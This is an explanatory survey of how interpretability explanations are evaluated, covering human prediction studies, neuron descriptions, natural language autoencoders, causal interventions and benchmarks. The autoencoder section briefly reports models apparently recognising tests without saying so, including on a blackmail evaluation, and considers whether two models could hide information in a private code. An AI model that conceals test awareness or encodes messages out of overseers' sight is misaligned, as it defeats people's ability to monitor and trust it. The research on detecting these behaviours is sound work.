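To test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior, researchers need to compare people's predictions with and without the explanation, because people can predict much of what a model does without any help. A competent model usually answers easy questions correctly, so anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict the model's answer.

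Utility also depends on the reader. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the field where the model is used, or the reverse. They therefore recommend checking whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way. A purely behavioural description can also have high utility, so high utility does not show that a description concerns the model's internals.

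### What people gain from explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests that isolated the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about the outputs of two small neural networks. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made their predictions without explanations, then studied explanations from one of five methods and made the same predictions again. The researchers chose inputs on which the networks were wrong as often as right, so that students could not succeed by working out the true answer.

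Only two of the study's twenty comparisons showed a clear gain. LIME, a method that lists the features that most influence a single prediction, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from an average of about 71%. Another method, which shows the reader a similar known case, added 9.5 points when students predicted the network's response to an edited input. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty comparisons. The margins of error were also wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so the study could have missed real benefits from the other methods.

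Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. For example, an explanation that combined four methods received some of the highest ratings but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. The network rated a review positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", and the rating became negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain the word, so students couldn't use it to predict the rating once the word was gone. After seeing the explanations, 7 of 13 students' predictions for this review were correct, about the same as guessing.

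A simple model is not necessarily easy for people to understand. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants learning how a model behaved could edit its inputs and see how the predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not improve their accuracy. This was true even for a linear model, which adds up one weight per word and which many researchers consider inherently interpretable.

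Unlike the classifiers in these studies, a generative model can write its own explanation. This is easier to read, but readers may gain more confidence than accuracy from it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. When people also saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

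*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar gap in a related task where people judged whether a model's answer was correct. Participants rated 56.5% of the model's reasoning traces as helpful for understanding how it reached its answer, compared with 83% for one type of explanation that a model wrote afterwards, independently of that reasoning. When participants found these later explanations helpful, they accepted the answer 69.3% of the time, but only 59.6% of their judgements were right.

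That study also shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure. Some participants distrusted an answer because its explanation was poor. Most of the answers in that group happened to be wrong, so distrust made the participants more accurate. A bad explanation can therefore appear to help if it makes people suspicious of a model that is often wrong. Hase and Bansal's balanced inputs guard against this problem, and any measurement of utility needs a similar precaution.

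### Using a language model as the reader

Human studies are slow and expensive, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often replace the human reader with another language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another model's outputs with the help of explanations, and trains a second predictor without them. It then uses the difference in accuracy, the same measure used with human readers, to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

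A model's explanation of its own answer often helps other models predict what it will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this and found that, for the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. There were exceptions, such as a question that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 explained in a highly misleading way.

But a description that helps an AI reader may not help people. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15, but human participants' by two. The comparison is inexact because, on one type of yes/no question, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, worse than guessing. This suggests that it often declined to answer and that some of its gain came from answering more often. Still, the judges agreed with people's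 predictions only about 60% of the time, which is weak when there are only two possible answers.

Researchers can automate both the writing and the reading of descriptions of a network's parts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then used only this description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between these simulated activations and the real ones. Researchers call this simulation scoring.

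Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that the description covered most of what activates the neuron strongly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these descriptions. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each description and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it.

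The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Even among these high scorers, a higher simulation score was not associated with better performance on the new test.

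The scoring method explains much of the discrepancy. Each score came from ten passages, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error can affect the score only if a passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random passages will, so the faulty description will almost always get a perfect score.

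EleutherAI, a research group, also reports that simulation scoring is biased toward descriptions that are too broad. The group tested an easier method called detection, in which a judge decides only whether a whole passage activates the unit, rather than estimating a value for each token. The result still depends on which passages the judge has to tell apart. A passage about Thursday tests the description "days of the week" much better than a random passage about cooking.

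Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions imply. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on one year with its activation on another should change the model's answer to "The year after 2023 is". They found little or no effect, even for the neurons whose descriptions had the highest confidence. One possible reason is that the model spreads the concept over many neurons, so changing one makes little difference. In that case, a description might be right about when a neuron fires but not help predict the effect of changing it.

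They add that English can be too vague for this purpose. For example, people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, so a researcher has to decide which texts fit a description before anyone can test it.

### What Goodfire's neuron study measured

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by having AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, rather than asking a model for a single guess based on examples. They also grouped each neuron's activity into "modes", the different jobs it does together with other neurons. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This supports the disputed view that networks don't generally represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

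The study has three headline results, which are easy to run together:

| Result | What the researchers did | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% rise in loss | Ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in each forward pass | Whether anyone can understand the remaining 7.8% |
| 95% detection accuracy | Had a judge use a description to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, tested against random text | Whether the description separates similar passages |
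| 73% of restorable damage recovered | Ablated a neuron and measured how far activations simulated from its description could undo the harm | How well the description covers weak activations, or many neurons at once |

The first result, which doesn't depend on the descriptions, shows that weak activations have little effect on the model's predictions on average, so a researcher can concentrate on the strong ones. But weak activations could still have large effects on a few inputs. A mechanism that matters in one passage out of a hundred thousand would barely change the loss, even though it might be the one a safety researcher cares about most.

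Detection at 95% is a better sign, because a description that fit its neuron badly could not reach it. But random passages are easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to Colorado, "American states" is too broad a description, but a judge using it would still reject most random passages correctly, because most have nothing to do with the United States. A stricter test would include passages about other states, such as Utah. Testing against random text therefore has the same problem that Huang and colleagues found in the older scores.

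The 73% figure is the most informative of the three because it measures the neuron's effect on the model as well as the pattern of its activations. A simulation might correlate well with the real activations and still miss the few that matter most. Scoring by the damage repaired gives those activations more weight. However, the 73% is a share of the damage that could be repaired, not of all the damage the ablation caused. If the best possible simulation could undo 80% of the damage, recovering 73% of that would undo about 58% of the total. The result also applies only where neurons fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and found that their descriptions became more precise as activations became stronger.

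In a further test, AI agents used the descriptions to write new passages, some of which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a description that only summarises a few examples. But because the agents worked from the descriptions, the test can't reveal other kinds of text that would also activate the neurons.

Recovering the effect of one neuron also does not show that a reader could recover the effects of thousands together, where small errors might cancel out or build up. The readers in the detection and simulation tests were language models, so neither result measures how useful the explanations are to people.

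testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by a pseudonymous blogger, makes a broader criticism. How interpretable a network appears depends on the text that researchers use to study it, and much of the original reason for studying internals was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that work well on ordinary text leave that problem unsolved.

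Success with one language model also does not settle the question for neural networks in general. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to interpret than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most.

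### What activates a neuron and what it does

Most automated descriptions cover only the texts that make a neuron fire. Its effect on the output is a separate matter. On input $x$, a neuron adds

$$a(x)\,w$$

to the residual stream. Its activation $a(x)$ depends on the text, while its output vector $w$ stays the same. A list of triggers helps a reader predict $a(x)$, but predicting what will happen if someone ablates the neuron also requires knowing what $w$ does.

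The neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the Gospel writer shows that a description of what triggers a neuron can leave out its effect. Shone and Dunlap point out that an existing automated description of this neuron's triggers does not mention "John". Someone with only that description might predict correctly when the neuron fires without knowing what it contributes. If they knew only that it adds "John", they could predict the effect of ablating it on a prompt where it is active, but not which prompts activate it.

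The sign of the activation matters too. This neuron has its effect when its activation is negative, so it adds the opposite of its output vector. A reader who looked up $w$ but overlooked the minus sign would expect ablation to make "John" more likely, when ablation makes "John" less likely.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to work out what an output vector does. It estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts, and lists the tokens that the change makes more likely. The output is readable, but Barez and colleagues point out that the lens works one token at a time. If it shows "photo", the neuron might contribute to "photoperiodism" or to another word that begins the same way.

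*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", because the context determines when it adds its fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both what triggers them and what they output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with vectors from trained methods. So descriptions of a neuron's triggers and descriptions of its outputs both contain usable information.

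A good description of one neuron may predict little about a complete behaviour. When Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so each was fairly easy to interpret, but none determined the answer alone.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation vector instead of a single neuron. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is trained to compress an activation and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of ordinary text.

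The method starts with three copies of a language model. The researchers leave one unchanged and take an activation $h$ from a chosen layer while it processes some text. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives that activation in place of a token and writes a description $z$. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new vector $\hat{h}$. It never has access to the original text or activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors,

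$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to the original activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write those that lead to a better reconstruction. Neither model is rewarded for whether the descriptions are true.

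Training directly from two copies of the model did not work, because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. As a warm start, they trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on pairs of activations and guesses. The finished NLA kept the style of these guesses, short paragraphs on separate topics, which is one reason its output reads like a report of the model's thoughts.

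The researchers measured reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. That training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

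Text that allowed better reconstruction was generally more informative. The team tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they already knew what information an activation should contain. Performance improved during training, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. These tests compare NLAs with one another and do not show that an NLA is the best way to get the information, since a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

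Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description of the activation at the line break suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

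This result could mean only that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, which avoids that problem, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The unaltered model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the steering vector probably affected something that precedes the choice of number. However, the setup was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

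NLAs also pointed to cases in which a model may have recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader look for signs of recognition in the descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript. The grader found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if the descriptions track the model's suspicion. But on a blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed fewer cases than the model's written reasoning did, so the percentages don't measure how strongly or how often a model suspects a test.

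### When readable text is false

NLA descriptions are easy to read, but many of their statements are false. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. On ordinary text, about 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's statements about general themes were supported, compared with 28% of statements that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of those about finer details. False statements were often related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA might name a real source that the text did not mention.

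An NLA can get better at reconstruction, the task it is trained on, while its descriptions become harder for people to use. With more training, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant and the quality of the writing declined. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

A possible explanation is that the two models had developed a private code that hid information in word choice or paragraph order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used did not depend on the exact wording.

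A description can be false and still allow excellent reconstruction. Suppose a verbaliser described every text about dogs as a text about boats, and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn to reverse the switch and reconstruct well, even from paraphrased descriptions, but a person who took the descriptions literally would be wrong every time.

Independent researchers came close to this case with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one NLA normally and another from a warm start that consisted almost entirely of false statements. The normal one explained 70% of the variance. The other explained 68%, although about 99% of its statements were still false at the end, which shows that good reconstruction is possible without true descriptions. Training removed irrelevant text more easily. When the researchers added the same sentence to every warm-start description, further training soon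 eliminated it. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The experiment used one small model and a small dataset, and its true-statement rates were far below those for Opus 4.6, so it does not establish how larger NLAs would behave.

True statements in a description were more likely than false ones to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding with another method.

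All of these checks concern statements about the input text, which a researcher can compare with the original, but nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a trick" that way. The verbaliser is itself a language model and might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Barez and colleagues warn that this type of tool may partly reconstruct the input and then infer an explanation from it, and cite studies that found this problem common and severe in existing verbalisers.

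Researchers can still make good use of an NLA. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples. A description can be useful for auditing in this way even if some of its sentences are false, but to meet the definition of interpretability, every claim it makes about the model has to be true.

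Even a completely accurate NLA would meet only part of that definition. It describes what one activation contains at one point in the text. Unlike the account of the induction circuit, it doesn't explain how the model computed that activation or how later layers will use it.

### Descriptions that only an AI can use

The reconstructor is an extreme case of an AI reader. It can turn a false description into an accurate activation because it has learned what the verbaliser's errors mean. If making good predictions from a text were enough to understand it, the reconstructor would understand descriptions that mislead every human reader.

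AI readers are still useful because they can test hundreds of thousands of descriptions, whereas Hase and Bansal's study of five explanation methods took 39 sessions with students. AI agents can also search and summarise far more descriptions than a person could read. And if an AI uses a description to correctly predict the result of an intervention, the description has passed a real test, even if no person has read it.

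A test in which an AI reads the description and makes a prediction does not show that a person could have made the same prediction. The AI may fill gaps in the description with knowledge that people lack, or may already be good at predicting a model similar to itself. Comparing its predictions with and without the description removes some of this advantage, but a description that helps the AI may still not help a person. Someone who relies on the AI's verdict also needs a reason to trust the AI, which is a serious difficulty if the purpose was to find out whether a model of that kind is trustworthy.

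Under the definition used here, a description that only an AI can use is not an interpretation, however useful it may be, but it could become part of one. For example, an AI might take a description of thousands of neurons and tell a researcher which few matter for a particular answer and what should happen if the researcher ablates them. This shorter account is then the description that people must be able to use. The researcher can use it to predict the result, then run the ablation to check whether the AI's summary was right.

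## How an intervention tests a description

An intervention is a fair test only if the researcher says what should happen before running it. Afterwards, it is easy to read almost any result as support. A causal test therefore follows a fixed order:

1. State the description: which part of the network it concerns, what that part represents or computes, and on which inputs this should hold.
2. Work out from the description alone how the output will change.
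3. Carry out the intervention.
4. Measure the output in the same terms as the prediction.
5. Repeat the intervention on a control.

Barez and colleagues recommend using as a control a random set of components the same size as the set under test, like the random heads in the induction-head experiments.

The strength of the test depends mostly on the prediction. "Ablating this head will make the model worse" gives a weak test, since removing almost any part of a network might do some harm. "Giving this head its activation from another sentence will change the answer from Mary to John" gives a much stronger test, because few rival descriptions predict that change.

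### Why correlation is not enough

Researchers often start by observing that an activation rises and falls with some concept. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab uses a small network that adds three numbers to show why this observation isn't enough. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in it whose activation always equals the sum of the first two numbers.

The network may not use that unit. If the unit's outgoing weights are zero, its activation can match the sum perfectly while the network computes the sum using other units.

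The choice of inputs can also create the match. If every input consists of consecutive numbers, such as (1,2,3) and (4,5,6), the sum of the first two is always twice the first number plus one. A unit that holds only the first number then correlates perfectly with the sum.

Probes add another problem because they can do some of the computation themselves. If one unit holds the first number and another holds the second, a linear probe can learn to add them and output the sum with perfect accuracy, even though the network has not yet added them at that layer.

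These problems also occur in real language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised representations, and others in which probes detected features that the model did not use. Probes can still find candidates with little effort, and the Stanford researchers use them to decide which parts of a network to test.

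### Swapping one value in an addition

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. To test the claim that a unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, a researcher runs the network on (4,5,7) and records the unit's activation, then runs the network on (1,2,3) with the unit's activation replaced by the recorded one.

If the description is right, the unit now contributes 4 + 5 = 9. The third number, 3, still comes from the current input, so the network should output 12. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 for one input and 16 for the other, so it could not produce 12 just by copying either answer. Other descriptions of the unit predict other outputs:

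| What the unit holds | Sum after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + (5 + 7) | 13 |
| Only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

The researcher would learn much less from an ablation with a vague prediction, such as "the network will get the sum wrong." Setting the unit to zero makes the total wrong whether the unit holds the first number, the sum of the first two or the sum of the last two, so the result would not show which of these it holds.

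With a poorly chosen second input, a false description can pass the interchange test too. If the second input is (4,5,6) instead of (4,5,7), a unit that holds the sum of the first two numbers gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, and a unit that holds the sum of the last two gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The results match because each number in (4,5,6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1,2,3), so carrying over any two of them adds 6.

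Even (4,5,7) leaves some ambiguity when the description fails. An output of 9 could mean that the unit holds only the first number or only the second, and an output of 13 could mean that it holds the last two numbers or the first and third. The input (2,4,7) would avoid this ambiguity. Its numbers exceed those in (1,2,3) by 1, 2 and 4, so each combination the unit might hold would give a different total, from 6 to 13.

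The input (4,5,6) can be a good choice. The Stanford post pairs it with (1,3,5), and the description then predicts 14, which no other combination of the three numbers gives. Whether a second input is good depends on the first input and on the rival descriptions the researcher wants to exclude.

The same problem arises with language. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of second sentence largely determines what a test measures. If the second sentence replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to an unrelated one, not how it chooses between Mary and John.

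### Matching a whole algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends this test from a single unit to a complete algorithm. It compares two causal models. The low-level model $L$ is the network, with activations as its variables. The high-level model $H$ is a short algorithm, with variables such as "the sum of the first two numbers". An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of activations and a rule for translating their values into values of the variable. It leaves out activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

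The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $\tau$ translates that state into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

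Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results.

Suppose the input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. For a second input, a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles, only the second pair matches, and the answer is again False. A researcher then runs the algorithm on the first input but takes the result of the first check from the second input. Now neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm returns True. A network that implements this algorithm must also change its answer from False to True when the researcher replaces the corresponding activations with those from the second input.

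Three shapes give 81 possible inputs. That makes 6,561 ways to choose an input and a source for one swapped value, and 531,441 ways to choose an input and separate sources for two swapped values. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and confirmed that the network and the algorithm agreed on all of these interventions.

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is

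$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{out}(L_i) = \mathrm{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\}\right],$$

the share of interchange interventions, drawn from a distribution $P$, after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If both activations always come from the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. With different inputs it is harder to satisfy. The Stanford post reports that networks can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fall short on interchange intervention accuracy, because they have found a solution that differs from the proposed algorithm.

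The score depends heavily on which interventions the researcher includes. In the addition network, a unit that holds the sum of the last two numbers would score 100% as "the sum of the first two" if every test used pairs of inputs like (1,2,3) and (4,5,6). An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction therefore leaves open how to measure the difference between the network and the algorithm, how often each intervention should occur, and how to combine the results. One earlier proposal takes the largest difference instead of the average, which suits a safety claim better if a single failure would be unacceptable.

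Real networks may spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping one neuron transfers only part of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the search uses the outcomes of swaps to find the right coordinates, a fair test needs pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

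Adding a steering vector can push activations to values that no input would produce, as Geiger and colleagues note. Interchange interventions have an advantage here because the swapped activation, at least, comes from the network's processing of a real input.

### Causal scrubbing

A description also implies that some changes should make no difference. If a unit holds only the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its activation on (1,2,3) with its activation on (0,3,9) should leave the output at 6, since both sums are 3. If the unit held only the first number, the replacement would lower the output to 5.

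Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this idea to a whole network at once, working back from the output to the inputs. It replaces each activation that matters according to the description with one from a random input that the description treats as equivalent, and replaces irrelevant activations with ones from any input. If the description is accurate, the network should perform as well as before, and any loss of performance indicates how much the description misses.

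In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed description is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines their results, while C has no role. Take the inputs (5,6,7) and (8,0,4). The description implies that:

- A's activations are interchangeable, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
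- B's are not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- D's are interchangeable, because the overall answer is yes for both inputs.
- C can take its activation from any input.

The method also tests which inputs each component depends on. A should depend only on the first number, so the method replaces the second and third numbers that reach A with random ones.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test a description of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the description, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The researchers replaced a head's output with the output it gives on another string for which the same check has the same result.

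The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs because the usual ablations test a slightly different claim. A researcher who calls a component irrelevant usually means that its activations carry no useful information for the task. Setting them to zero tests whether the network can work without the component, and zero may be a value that the rest of the network has never received there. The average activation can be just as unusual. An activation from another input stays within the normal range but is unrelated to the current input. Activations from many different inputs may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

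The less specific a description is, the more easily it passes causal scrubbing. If a description treats every detail of the input as important, no two inputs are equivalent, so the method has nothing to replace and performance cannot fall. This is another reason to require a compact description. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad description and making it more specific while checking that performance holds up.

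Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every incorrect description, because it tests only whether the network groups inputs as the description does. Geiger and colleagues add that it never intervenes on the proposed algorithm. The method can show that supposedly equivalent activations are interchangeable, but it does not test whether substituting a different value changes the answer as it would in the algorithm, which interchange interventions test directly.

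### Measuring the effect

Barez and colleagues give formulas for several properties that researchers often run together. Let $f$ be the model, $B$ a behaviour represented by a set of prompts, and $M$ a score for how strongly the model shows that behaviour. Let $S$ be the set of components in the description. The effect of an intervention on prompt $x$ is

$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})),$$

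where $S \leftarrow \tilde h$ means that the researcher has replaced the activations of $S$ with reference values, such as averages or activations from another prompt. Write $s(S,B)$ for the average effect over the prompts in $B$, and $\bar S$ for all the components outside $S$. Then

$$\mathrm{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]}, \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x_{[\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))]}{\mathbb{E}[M(f(x))]},$$

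$$\mathrm{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}.$$

The sum in the last formula covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

For example, suppose a model normally scores 4.0 on a task. Ablating $S$ lowers the score to 1.0, so necessity is 0.75. Ablating everything except $S$ leaves a score of 3.2, so sufficiency is 0.8. If ablating $S$ also changes two control behaviours' scores by 0.5 each, specificity is 3.0/(3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The necessity of 0.75 is impressive because ablating a random set of the same size might lower the original score only to 3.9, for a necessity of 0.025.

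When two heads do the same job, each can be sufficient without being necessary, so ablating either one may have no effect because the other takes over. The previous-token head in the induction circuit is necessary but not sufficient, because it cannot copy the next token by itself. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are all three of small, necessary and sufficient.

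These ratios are misleading if a useless model does not score zero. On yes/no questions, an empty circuit can get half the answers right by guessing, which gives it a sufficiency of 0.5 if the full model gets them all right. Specificity depends on the choice of controls. Adding another control behaviour can lower the score but never raise it, so a value based on two controls is not comparable with one based on twenty.

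None of these three measures compares the result with a numerical prediction. For that, let $a(S,x)$ be the effect that an interpretability method predicts for $S$ on prompt $x$. Barez and colleagues propose two comparisons:

$$\mathrm{Agreement} = \rho_x\big(a(S,x),\, s(S,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[|a(S,x) - s(S,x)|\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. If a method predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and the measured effects are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2. Correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to know which prompts depend most on a component. Someone who plans to remove a dangerous behaviour also needs to know the size of the effect.

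### What the benchmarks have found

Researchers used to choose their own tasks and scores, which made methods difficult to compare. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives them the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs. Its four tasks are choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Some models do too poorly on a task for it to be worth looking for a circuit. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92% of the name sentences right but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions.

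One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues score a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ by

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of two possible answers, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ fixes the problem with guessing, because an empty circuit now scores 0 and the full network scores 1.

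A circuit's score depends on how many connections the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. Some components make a model worse at its task, and a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, the full network's score. Mueller and colleagues therefore summarise the results in two ways. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards scores above 1, which suits a researcher who wants to know what helps the model succeed. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full network's score, which suits a researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

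Attribution methods and mask-optimisation methods found the best circuits. Attribution methods estimate the effect of an intervention from gradients instead of carrying it out. Barez and colleagues explain that a basic version needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every connection, whereas direct testing needs a separate run for each. Mask-optimisation methods learn which connections they can remove without changing the behaviour. They often find smaller circuits, but their results can vary with the training settings.

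The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues swap the contents of the proposed location between inputs and check whether the output changes as it should. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This result counts against using sparse autoencoders to locate a chosen variable, but the comparison favours DAS because researchers train it on the outcomes of swaps for that variable, while sparse autoencoders learn their features without any information about which variable will be tested.

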